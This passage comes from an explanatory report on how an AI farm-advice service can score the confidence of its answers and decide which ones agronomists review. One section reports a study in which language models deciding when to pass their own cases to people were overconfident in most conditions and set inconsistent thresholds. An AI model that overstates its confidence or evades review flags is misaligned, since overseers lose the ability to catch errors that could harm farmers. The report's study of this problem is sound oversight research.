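4. It marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient reported, and derives a score from 0 to 100.

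The score in this example is 30 because the fever fits but several decisive symptoms are missing. Nobody seems to have built a farm version, though one is easy to imagine. For Wu's spraying plan, the second search would be for fomesafen, and the results would show that both the crop and the drone spraying contradict the instructions for its use. The plan should then get a very low score, even if all ten drafts had recommended it.

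### Calibration and ranking

A score can be good in two ways, and a service needs to know which one it is getting. One is calibration, the match between scores and facts: of the answers scored 80%, about 80% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, the service sorts graded answers into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the average score and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

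| Average score in the band | Answers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 65% | 15 points |
| 50% | 100 | 50% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.5 percentage points. Because the ECE is an average, it can be low even when the scores for particular topics are wrong. Scores of 90% could be too low for questions about maize and far too high for questions about goats, and the two errors would cancel out if the service pooled the questions.

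The other quality of a good score is ranking, meaning that wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of wrong answers the service would flag against the share of right answers it would flag. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores lower than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.4. The wrong answer has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Scores assigned at random would average 50%.

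A score can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. If 90% of a service's answers are right and it scores every answer at 90%, its calibration is perfect, but the scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98%, the ranking is perfect but the calibration is poor, because none of the answers scored at 98% are right. Real scores can be nearly as lopsided. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that semantic entropy on the small model Llama-3.2-1B reached an AUROC (which measures ranking) of 77% on one benchmark, with an ECE (calibration error) of 45 points.

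Ranking is enough for a service that wants its reviewers to see the most doubtful 10% of answers each day. A service that wants to send only answers with at least a 95% chance of being right also needs calibration.

### Recalibrating with graded answers

Poor calibration is the easier of the two problems to fix. Entropy isn't on a scale from 0 to 100%, and agreement of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the answer is right. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) treats such signals as raw evidence and argues that a system has to learn from labelled cases how to convert them into a probability of success.

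For a farm service, the labelled cases would be answers graded by agronomists. Suppose they grade a random sample of 300 answers about doses, without seeing the scores, and the service sorts the results by agreement:

| Agreement among ten drafts | Graded answers | Correct | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| 0.5 or less | 40 | 18 | 45% |

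From then on, the 30 ml answer with an agreement of 0.7 gets a score of 65%, and ten identical answers get 92%. Because there are so few cases, the new figures have a margin of error of about 4 points either way in the top row, 12 in the middle row and 15 in the bottom row. A common refinement is to fit a smooth rising curve through all 300 answers, so that the score at each level of agreement also draws on answers at other levels.

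A few hundred grades are less informative when errors are rare. If only 3% of answers are wrong, 300 random ones contain about nine mistakes. The service can use the agronomists' time better by having them grade a larger share of the low-scoring answers, but it then has to correct for the uneven sampling. If they grade every low-scoring answer but only one in ten of the others, each graded answer from the others has to count ten times.

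Recalibration can't fix the ranking, because it gives all answers with the same raw score the same new score. In the example, 16 of the 200 answers in the top row were wrong. Recalibration provides a useful estimate that about 8% of such answers are wrong, but it can't show which ones.

The new scores also apply only to questions like those in the sample. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more demanding method that retrains the model itself to state better percentages. With a score that drew on several answers, this method reduced the ECE from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in the training. On unfamiliar questions the ECE fell from 30.5 to 18.2, which is still slightly worse than the 17.6 on familiar questions before retraining. A farm service should therefore expect to grade a new sample when it adds a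 crop or a language, or changes the model.

### How the scores compare in tests

No one appears to have published a test of any of these scores on farmers' questions. The comparisons from 2026 use exam questions, medical cases and audio clips, so a farm service can use them as a guide to which scores to try first, but not to predict how well those scores will work on farmers' questions.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ran the most useful comparison for a service with a limited budget. They tested three mid-sized open models that reason at length before answering (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. The combined score is the plain average of agreement and the model's stated percentage. For example, if the seven drafts that gave 30 ml also stated an average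 confidence of 90%, the combined score would be 0.8. The table gives the AUROC for each method, and biology is the subject closest to farming.

| Score | Drafts | Mathematics | Biology | All sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 1 | 71.3% | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Stated percentage | 8 | 81.4% | 77.1% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Agreement | 2 | 70.6% | 64.8% | 66.6% | 63.3% |
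| Agreement | 8 | 79.4% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Combined | 2 | 84.2% | 79.4% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| Combined | 8 | 88.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

Two drafts with the combined score beat eight drafts with either score alone. This is probably because two drafts can only agree or disagree, which leaves many ties, and the stated percentages break them. Six more drafts add little outside mathematics. This is good news for a farm service, which can afford one extra draft but perhaps not nine.

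Even at 79.4% in biology, a wrong answer outscores a right one in about a fifth of pairs. The stated percentage from a single draft also ranged from 57% in law to 79% in business and engineering, and nobody knows where in that range pest control would fall.

Open-ended medical cases are closer to what farmers ask, but results on them are less consistent. Ren and colleagues tested their 27 methods on three sets of about 170 to 230 cases each, with Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1. On two of the sets, asking the model for its confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses best. On the third, drawn from medical licensing exams, it did poorly, and methods based on repeated answers did better. With Llama-3.1, one token-based score reached 77% on the exam cases but 50%, no better than chance, on another set. MedConf did better than all of them, with an AUROC 13 points above the average of the other methods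 on one set. However, its inventors ran the test, and it needs several model calls and a second search for every answer.

The scores also pick out different answers. Chen and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-32B answer school science questions and took the 10% of answers that each method rated most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and P(True) had a Jaccard similarity (the number of answers on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.08. About 15 in every 100 answers on one list were therefore also on the other, compared with about 10 for two random lists. A service that switched from one score to the other would send its reviewers mostly different answers. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores don't all measure the same thing. This may also be why combining them works so well.

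For these reasons, a small local test is more valuable than any published ranking. A service can also use the 300 answers it has graded for recalibration to get a rough AUROC for each score it is considering.

### Why models guess

Confidence scores would matter less if models reliably admitted when they didn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers have instead rewarded them for guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers who train and choose models for high marks on such tests will end up with models that guess. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and declining would be better.

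The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall that subtracts points for wrong answers. It also reports how often each model guesses. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate varies widely among leading models. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Newer models don't necessarily guess less. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

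A model with a guessing rate of 50% can get far fewer than half its answers wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 48. Together with its guessing rate, that implies about 65% right, 17% wrong, and 17% partial or declined. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and about 5% wrong, and about 37% were partial or declined.

If a service sent every declined question to an agronomist, Carbon would give far fewer wrong answers than the other model but create up to twice as much work for the agronomists. The better choice depends on how many agronomists are available. The questions in this test are deliberately hard and measure what a model remembers, so a service with a good knowledge base should see lower figures for both models. The difference between them may well remain, though, and it means that the choice of model partly determines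 what reviewers see.

### What changes with farm questions

Farm answers usually contain several claims. A reply about a pest may name a product, a dose, a time to spray and a waiting period before harvest, and ten drafts of it will never match word for word. The usual solution is to split the draft into separate claims and score each one, an approach that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* traces to work from 2023 and 2024. Suppose all ten drafts name the same product, seven give the same dose, nine the same time of spraying, and only four the same waiting period. The average agreement is 0.75, which looks tolerable, but the waiting period scores only 0.4, so the reviewer knows to check it.

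Long answers also have more chances to go wrong. If an answer has six claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole answer has a 0.95⁶, or about 74%, chance of being right. A service can weight the claims by how much harm an error would do, so that a doubtful dose counts for more than a doubtful remark about mulch. However, scoring individual claims does not detect omissions, such as a missing warning to keep the spray away from a pond.

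Disagreement can also be harmless, since many farm questions have more than one right answer. If three products work equally well against a pest, ten drafts may split among them, and the system will flag the low agreement even though every draft is correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies this situation. In a farm service, the simplest remedy is probably to count all products that the register approves for that crop and pest as the same answer.

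A question that lacks a key fact causes the reverse problem, because the model may fill the gap the same way every time. Ren and colleagues concluded from their medical cases that a score should also reflect whether the patient had given enough information. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) proposes measuring this directly by asking the model whether the information so far is enough to establish that its answer is the only correct one. Some farm chatbots avoid the problem by asking the farmer for the necessary details before answering. One is Krishi Sathi, a Hindi and English service described in *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025). A score for its answers would at least apply to a complete question.

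Less is known about how well a model's stated confidence predicts its accuracy in languages other than English. The best evidence comes from *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which used Brazilian university entrance exams. Answers given with high confidence were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. But Portuguese is among the best-documented languages and exam questions are well defined, so the result is weak evidence about a question in Odia or Gikuyu. There seem to be no comparable figures for languages with little written text.

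Many farm services avoid some of this uncertainty by translating the question and drafting the answer in English. The score then applies only to the English draft, not the translation the farmer hears. If the model writes in the farmer's language instead, token probabilities are harder to interpret. *CLSGen* notes that they depend on how the model splits words into pieces, and it may split words from a rare language into many small ones. Either way, the service needs a separate set of graded answers for each language before it can trust the numbers.

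In the usual design, the score does not detect speech recognition errors. In the Indian trial where "mushroom" was transcribed as "mosquitoes", the model received a clear question. Ten drafts could agree, and a judge and the retrieved passages could support them, but the farmer would still have no advice about mushrooms. If GPT-4o's ratings of the Hindi FarmerChat transcripts are right, about 63% of the transcripts leave the advice unchanged. An answer with a 95% chance of being correct for the transcribed question then has only about a 60% chance of being correct for the question the farmer asked.

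If a service has calibrated both confidence scores, it could multiply them in this way for each question. It could instead generate each repeated draft from the recording, with the speech recogniser producing a different transcript each time. Doubt about the word "mushroom" would then show up as disagreement among the answers.

Models that take in sound directly can do this without a transcript. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) tested confidence scores on such models with questions about audio clips. Semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat scores based on token probabilities alone, as they often do with text, though the ranking was less stable in some tests. The clips came from standard research collections, and a call from a farmer in a windy field with someone else talking nearby would be much harder.

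## Setting the threshold below which an answer is reviewed

A calibrated confidence score shows how likely a draft answer is to be right, but not whether that likelihood is high enough to send the answer without review. A 90% chance may be fine for advice on mulch but far too low for advice on a weedkiller dose. To set the threshold, a service has to weigh the time and money a review takes against the harm a mistake could do.

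### The cost rule

Suppose a review costs *c*, a wrong answer that reaches the farmer costs *w*, and a draft has a probability *p* of being correct. Sending the draft at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w*. If a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks it first, the cost is *c*, however good or bad the draft was. A review is therefore worthwhile when *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × *w*, which rearranges to

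*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

If a wrong answer costs five times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace this rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the reject option, which lets a recognition system decline to classify an item. Weather forecasters call the same comparison the cost-loss model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies that model to the review of possibly faulty answers. If an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss from a faulty answer, but not when it costs 40%.

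Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, which is rarely the case in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues later showed that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. But the estimates don't always need to be exact, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold an answer falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a threshold of 0.8, the service sends a draft whether its true chance of being correct is 88% or 96%. Agronomists who grade answers to improve the scores should therefore concentrate on those near the threshold.

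Estimating *c* and *w* is harder than the algebra. For a farm service, *c* should include the harm of making the farmer wait as well as the reviewer's time. The cost *w* is an average over all wrong answers, including those that farmers ignore. If a review costs $1 and one wrong answer in 20 leads to a loss of $100, *w* is $5, or 5*c*. If the loss is $500 instead, *w* is 25*c*. These amounts are invented, but a service could roughly estimate its own from complaints and crop prices.

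Wu's spraying plan, an extreme case, cost him about $22,000. Even if farmers carried out only one in ten wrong plans of that kind, *w* would be $2,200 and the threshold would exceed 99.9%. No confidence score can realistically support that much certainty, so it makes more sense to have a person review every such plan than to set a threshold.

Treating *c* as fixed is a simplification, because reviewers' time becomes more valuable as a backlog grows. *Queue & AI* (2026) finds that the service should review fewer drafts when this happens.

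### Reviewers who miss errors

Real reviewers overlook some mistakes. Let *s* be the catch rate, the share of wrong answers shown to reviewers that they correct. A reviewed answer is then still wrong with probability (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*), and the total expected cost of reviewing it is *c* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*) × *w*. This is lower than the cost of sending the draft unreviewed when

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*s* × *w*)

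With *w* = 5*c* and *s* = 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.75. Less effective reviewers should see fewer answers, because each review prevents less harm. If *s* × *w* is no larger than *c*, the threshold is zero or below and no draft is worth reviewing. This may be true for some questions about today's maize price.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) corrects the threshold slightly differently. It assumes that a reviewed item is wrong with a fixed probability *r*, no matter how good the draft was, which gives a threshold of 1 − *r* − *c*/*w*. Shaikh derives the same formula for a small model that hands work to a stronger one. The formula suits a reviewer who ignores the draft and answers from scratch. The catch rate better describes someone who reads the draft looking for mistakes, as most farm reviewers probably would.

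The catch-rate formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct answer. If they turn a share *h* of the correct answers into wrong ones, the threshold becomes (*s* − *c*/*w*)/(*s* + *h*). With *w* = 25*c* and *s* = 0.8, spoiling 5% of correct answers lowers the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.89. Drafts with a 90% chance of being right would then be better left unreviewed. The value of 0.8 is an assumption, so a service would have to measure its own catch rate.

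### An example with 1,000 questions a day

The table shows a hypothetical service that receives 1,000 questions a day and sorts the drafts into four bands by calibrated score. It uses no other rules, and its reviewers catch 80% of errors. The net gain is the average harm that one review prevents, *s* × (1 − *p*) × *w*, minus the cost of the review.

| Chance of being correct | Drafts a day | Wrong drafts | Net gain per review if *w* = 5*c* | Net gain per review if *w* = 25*c* |
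|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 12 | −0.92*c* | −0.6*c* |
| 90% | 250 | 25 | −0.6*c* | +1*c* |
| 70% | 100 | 30 | +0.2*c* | +5*c* |
| 40% | 50 | 30 | +1.4*c* | +11*c* |

Altogether, 97 drafts are wrong. If *w* = 5*c*, the threshold is 0.75 and the service flags the lowest two bands. These contain 150 answers, including 60 of the wrong drafts, so the flag rate (the share of all answers sent to reviewers) is 15%. If *w* = 25*c*, as it might be for pesticide questions, the threshold is 0.95 and the service flags 400 answers, including 85 of the wrong drafts.

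A service can use both thresholds, 0.95 for drafts about pesticides and 0.75 for all others. If a fifth of the drafts in every band were about pesticides, the service would flag 200 drafts a day, 80 about pesticides and 120 about other topics.

The table also shows that, with *w* = 5*c*, reviewing the whole 70% band gains only 20*c* a day, so a service short of agronomists could skip that band and lose little. Reviewing the 40% band gains 70*c* a day with half as many reviews.

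Biased scores can do more harm than a slightly wrong threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that any systematic bias raises the expected cost, because scores that are 10 points too high have the same effect as a threshold that is 10 points too low. In the example, the 70% band would appear as 80% and clear the 0.75 threshold, so its 30 wrong answers would go out every day without review. If the threshold were 0.95, the 90% band would pass instead, and its 25 wrong answers would go out unreviewed.

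### The rule in content moderation

Content moderators have used the cost rule with real cost estimates, which no farm service seems to have published. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) multiplied reviewers' time by their hourly pay to get *c*, the cost of a review, and estimated *w*, the cost of a mistake, from the customers a company would lose through undetected errors. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as a mistake.

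They then trained a small classifier to predict whether a language model had judged a post correctly, using the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had flagged the evidence or the policy as unclear. On English texts judged by GPT-4o mini, the classifier reached an AUROC of 93%, compared with 84% for the best simple score. It sent 148 of about 900 items to reviewers, while the cheapest simple score sent 331. The published costs imply that both caught roughly 100 of the 150 errors, so the classifier cut reviews by more than half while missing about as many errors.

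The dollar savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell to $38, from $127 with no review. But their formula credits each caught error twice, since it removes the cost of the error and then subtracts the same amount as a saving. Counting it once gives about $123 with the classifier and about $219 with the simple score, so reviewing with a poor score can cost more than sending every answer unreviewed. When a mistake costs only about one and a half times as much as a review, even a good score saves little. The double credit may also be why their best threshold was near 0.5, although 1 − *c*/*w* gives 0.36.

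### Choosing from a risk-coverage curve

A service that can't put a price on a wrong answer may still know what error rate it would accept, or how many reviews it can afford. It can choose its threshold from a risk-coverage curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of cases that the system answers itself, and risk as the error rate among those cases. For the service in the example, the curve has four points:

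| Bands sent without review | Coverage | Wrong answers among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 12 of 600 | 2.0% |
| 98% and 90% | 85% | 37 of 850 | 4.4% |
| 98%, 90% and 70% | 95% | 67 of 950 | 7.1% |
| All four | 100% | 97 of 1,000 | 9.7% |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. A service can set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. In the farm advice example, limiting the risk to 5% gives a coverage of 85%. A service whose agronomists can read 150 answers a day would reach the same threshold by setting a minimum coverage. The risk doesn't include errors that reviewers miss, so it isn't the error rate for the whole service.

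The curve also shows how many reviews a better score could save. To get the risk down to 2%, this service has to flag 400 answers a day. A perfect score would flag only wrong answers, and 79 would be enough, because 18 of the remaining 921 would be wrong, or just under 2%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the general minimum. If a share *m* of answers is wrong and the target is *a*, the service has to flag at least (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of all answers, here (0.097 − 0.02)/0.98, or 7.9%. The other 321 reviews a day are needed only because the score can't separate right from wrong answers within a band.

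With a target error rate, but not with the cost rule, extra easy questions can let more doubtful answers go out without review. Suppose farmers start asking 1,000 more questions a day about the weather, and the service answers 99% of them correctly. It could then send the 70% band without review as well, and the risk would still be just under 4%, even though the answers in that band would be no safer than before.

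### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The example assumes that the service knows its error rates exactly. A real service has to estimate them from graded answers, and a lucky sample can make a threshold look safer than it is. Suppose agronomists grade 300 answers that scored above the threshold and find 6 wrong, or 2%. If the true error rate were 3.9%, about one such sample in 20 would contain 6 or fewer wrong answers, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3.9%.

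Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use such bounds to choose a threshold. They developed the method for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer, but it works for any answers that someone can grade as right or wrong. A farm service with a target of 5% would proceed like this:

1. Agronomists grade a random sample of answers with all kinds of scores.
2. The service starts with a high threshold and calculates the upper bound on the error rate for the answers above it.
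3. It lowers the threshold a step at a time and recalculates the bound.
4. It stops when the bound exceeds 5%, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

With invented grades, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Graded answers above it | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.85 | 450 | 17 | 3.8% | 5.6% |

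The service would choose 0.90. The 0.85 threshold fails because its sample is too small to rule out an error rate above 5%, even though the measured rate is well below that. For the same reason, the service can't start with a threshold that very few answers reach. If 50 graded answers contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still 5.8%.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random splits of their data, with 500 graded examples in each. They set it to meet its target at least 90% of the time. With a target of 90% agreement with people about summaries, it succeeded in 91% of the splits. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value succeeded in 42%, and picking the threshold from the measured error rate, without a margin, succeeded in 48%. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, the figures were 91%, 0.1% and 54%. A service that leaves out the margin can therefore expect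 to miss its target about half the time. Adding the margin hardly reduced coverage on the summaries, from 58% to 56%, although the two methods also used different mixes of models.

The comparisons the system held back were also harder for people. Annotators agreed 82% of the time on those and 90% on the rest. Farm reviewers may likewise find flagged answers harder than average, so a catch rate measured on ordinary answers could be too high for flagged ones.

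Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) explains that it controls the expected error, averaged over many possible samples of graded answers. The learn-then-test method, like the procedure of Jung and colleagues, instead makes it very likely that the threshold chosen from one sample meets the target. A service usually sets its threshold from one graded sample, so it should prefer the stronger guarantee.

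### When the guarantee fails

Like recalibrated scores, both kinds of guarantee hold only for questions that resemble the graded ones. When the rains come, farmers may switch from questions about planting dates to questions about fungal diseases, which the model may answer less well. A pest that has just reached the region won't appear in any graded answer. The guarantee can also fail when farmers ask in a new language.

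Tests with other kinds of data show that this problem is serious. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* reports that thresholds set on one data set and used on another missed their target in 14 of 16 cases. Versions that kept adjusting the threshold did no better. Even a change in the mix of familiar questions can make a threshold miss its target. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single threshold did so in 31% to 39% of trials after the share of hard questions rose. But Jung and colleagues' guarantee still held when they graded the output of some chatbots and tested the threshold on others.

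Separate thresholds for different groups of questions kept the error at or near the target when the mix changed, but in one comparison in the same study, grouping questions by subject and difficulty cut coverage from 85% to 48%. Separate thresholds also require more grading. Five crops in two languages, with 300 graded answers for each combination, would take 3,000 grades. Separate thresholds don't help with a new pest, which belongs to no existing group. It is probably safest to flag every question about it until agronomists have graded enough answers.

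The guarantee also depends on how accurate the grading is. If agronomists accept an outdated dose as correct, the upper bound is calculated as if it were.

### Learning where the reviewer is strong

So far the catch rate has been the same for every question, but an agronomist who knows maize well may be little help with goats. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed a method called learning to defer, which accounts for such differences. In their example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. An ordinary threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. An ordinary threshold is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer is equally good at every case.

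When only accuracy counts, Mozannar and Sontag's ideal rule is to hand a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. When reviews also cost something, Shaikh's formula applies, using the expert's accuracy on that kind of question. Suppose *w* = 25*c*, and an agronomist working from scratch is right about maize 97% of the time and about goat diseases 50% of the time. The thresholds are 0.97 − 0.04 = 0.93 for maize and 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46 for goats. The service should therefore flag a maize draft with an 85% chance of being right, but not a goat draft with a 60% chance, unless it can find a vet to review it.

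Some recent methods can also choose which expert to consult, such as a vet. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses both the expert and any extra information to give that expert, with a fee for each. A farm version might send the question to a plant pathologist and decide that a laboratory test is worth paying for.

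In practice, a program has to learn from past cases which ones the model handles well and which ones the person does. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs, using human annotators' labels for 5,000 of those in the training set. Their method was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a simpler one that estimated the accuracy of the model and the person separately. But it handed 48% of the photographs to the person, while the simpler method handed over 21%, and the experiment did not account for the person's time. A service short of agronomists might well prefer the simpler method.

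Few farm services have the data for either. Each training case needs the question, the correct answer and the expert's own answer. A service's review log covers only flagged drafts, so it doesn't show how reviewers would have handled the others. Reviewers also edit drafts instead of answering independently, and somebody else has to establish the correct answer. Even Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain.

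Researchers have found ways to use fewer expert labels. Standard training requires a label from every expert on every example, but in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) reached the same accuracy with less than 40% of those labels. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) avoided training altogether and needed up to 91% fewer labels per expert. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) tried to learn an expert's strengths from as few as 20 examples, though their experts were simulated and their images simple. Data on an expert can also go out of date within a working day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out that most methods treat an expert's reliability as fixed, although fatigue changes it.

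An expert may be more useful working with the model than taking over a case completely. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which combining the expert's information with the model's is more accurate than leaving the decision to either one. Farm reviewers who correct a draft already do something like this.

A simpler substitute for learning to defer is to estimate the catch rate for each broad subject and put it into the cost rule. A second expert could get rough estimates by checking a few dozen reviews per subject. With *w* = 5*c*, a catch rate of 0.9 on cereals gives a threshold of 0.78, and a rate of 0.4 on livestock gives 0.5. The low threshold for livestock would be a sign that the service is sending out doubtful answers that nobody on its staff can reliably improve.

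### Letting the model flag itself

A service could skip the threshold and simply ask the model whether a person should check its answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well models make that decision. They used eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, and four kinds of prediction for which they had records of what people really did or decided:

- whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking
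- whether a lender would approve a loan
- whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer would rate higher

They also tried moral dilemmas as a side check.

In each test, the model first received a case and a hint about how predictable it was (for example, that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700) and made a prediction. It then received its own prediction and chose either to act on it or to pass the case to a person. From many such choices, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju calculated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would pass half of its cases to a person.

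The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means that the model would send more than half of its cases for review even if the hint gave an accuracy of 100%. By the cost rule, a threshold of 53% makes sense if a mistake costs about twice as much as a review, and Llama 4 Maverick's 92% makes sense if it costs about 12 times as much. Nobody had told the models about costs at this stage, so none of these values was wrong in itself. But neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. If a service relied on the model to flag its own answers, switching between these two could suddenly and drastically change the reviewers' workload.

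The accuracy implied by the models' choices also differed from their real accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the implied accuracy from each model's choices after removing the hint, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments. Overconfidence was also largely unrelated to caution. For example, Mixtral 8x7B's implied accuracy was far too high, but it still passed on most cases.

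Some models made better choices when told how bad a wrong answer is compared with passing the case on. In this test, the prompt said a wrong answer was four times as bad, which makes the right threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model made the choice that follows from this threshold.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
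| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it was both told the costs and allowed to reason about them. With reasoning alone, its predictions were more accurate, but it sent fewer cases for review, so its choices were no better overall. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and improved most with both, though even then it made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

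Fine-tuning appeared to solve the problem only when the model was given the hint. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake and compare the result with the cost of passing the case on. With the hint, the trained model made almost perfect choices, including on the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training. Without the hint, its score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. With a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

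A farm service needs the model to estimate how likely its own answers are to be right. The training had taught it only to apply the cost rule, which a line of ordinary code can do without error.

All these tasks were yes-or-no decisions or choices between two options. Farm advice is open text that may contain a product, a dose and a date, and a farmer's question includes no hint about how predictable the answer is. Both differences probably make self-flagging harder. However, the eight models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may follow instructions about costs more reliably.

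A farm service should therefore use a program outside the model to decide which answers are reviewed. The service can prompt the model for a confidence percentage or several drafts, recalibrate the resulting score and have the program compare it with the threshold for that subject. When costs change, the service can then change one number instead of rewriting a prompt that the model may not follow as intended. The model can still trigger a review, as ASHABot did by answering "I don't know", but it shouldn't be able to cancel a flag set by a rule or the threshold.

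## The reviewers' queue and the farmer's wait

A flagged answer waits until a reviewer is free, and the wait grows much faster than the workload. The service in the earlier example flagged 150 of its 1,000 drafts a day, or 15 an hour over a ten-hour day. Suppose two reviewers share the work and each takes an average of six minutes per draft, so together they can finish 20 an hour. A draft then waits about 8 minutes on average before anyone opens it. If the number of flagged drafts rises by about a quarter, to 19 an hour, the average wait rises sevenfold, to about 56 minutes.

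### How the wait depends on the workload

These figures come from the Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges. For two reviewers it reduces to

average wait = review time × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the share of their time that the reviewers are busy. At 15 drafts an hour, ρ is 15/20, or 0.75, and the wait is 6 × 0.5625/0.4375, or 7.7 minutes. At 19 an hour, ρ is 0.95 and the wait is 6 × 0.9025/0.0975, or 55.5 minutes.

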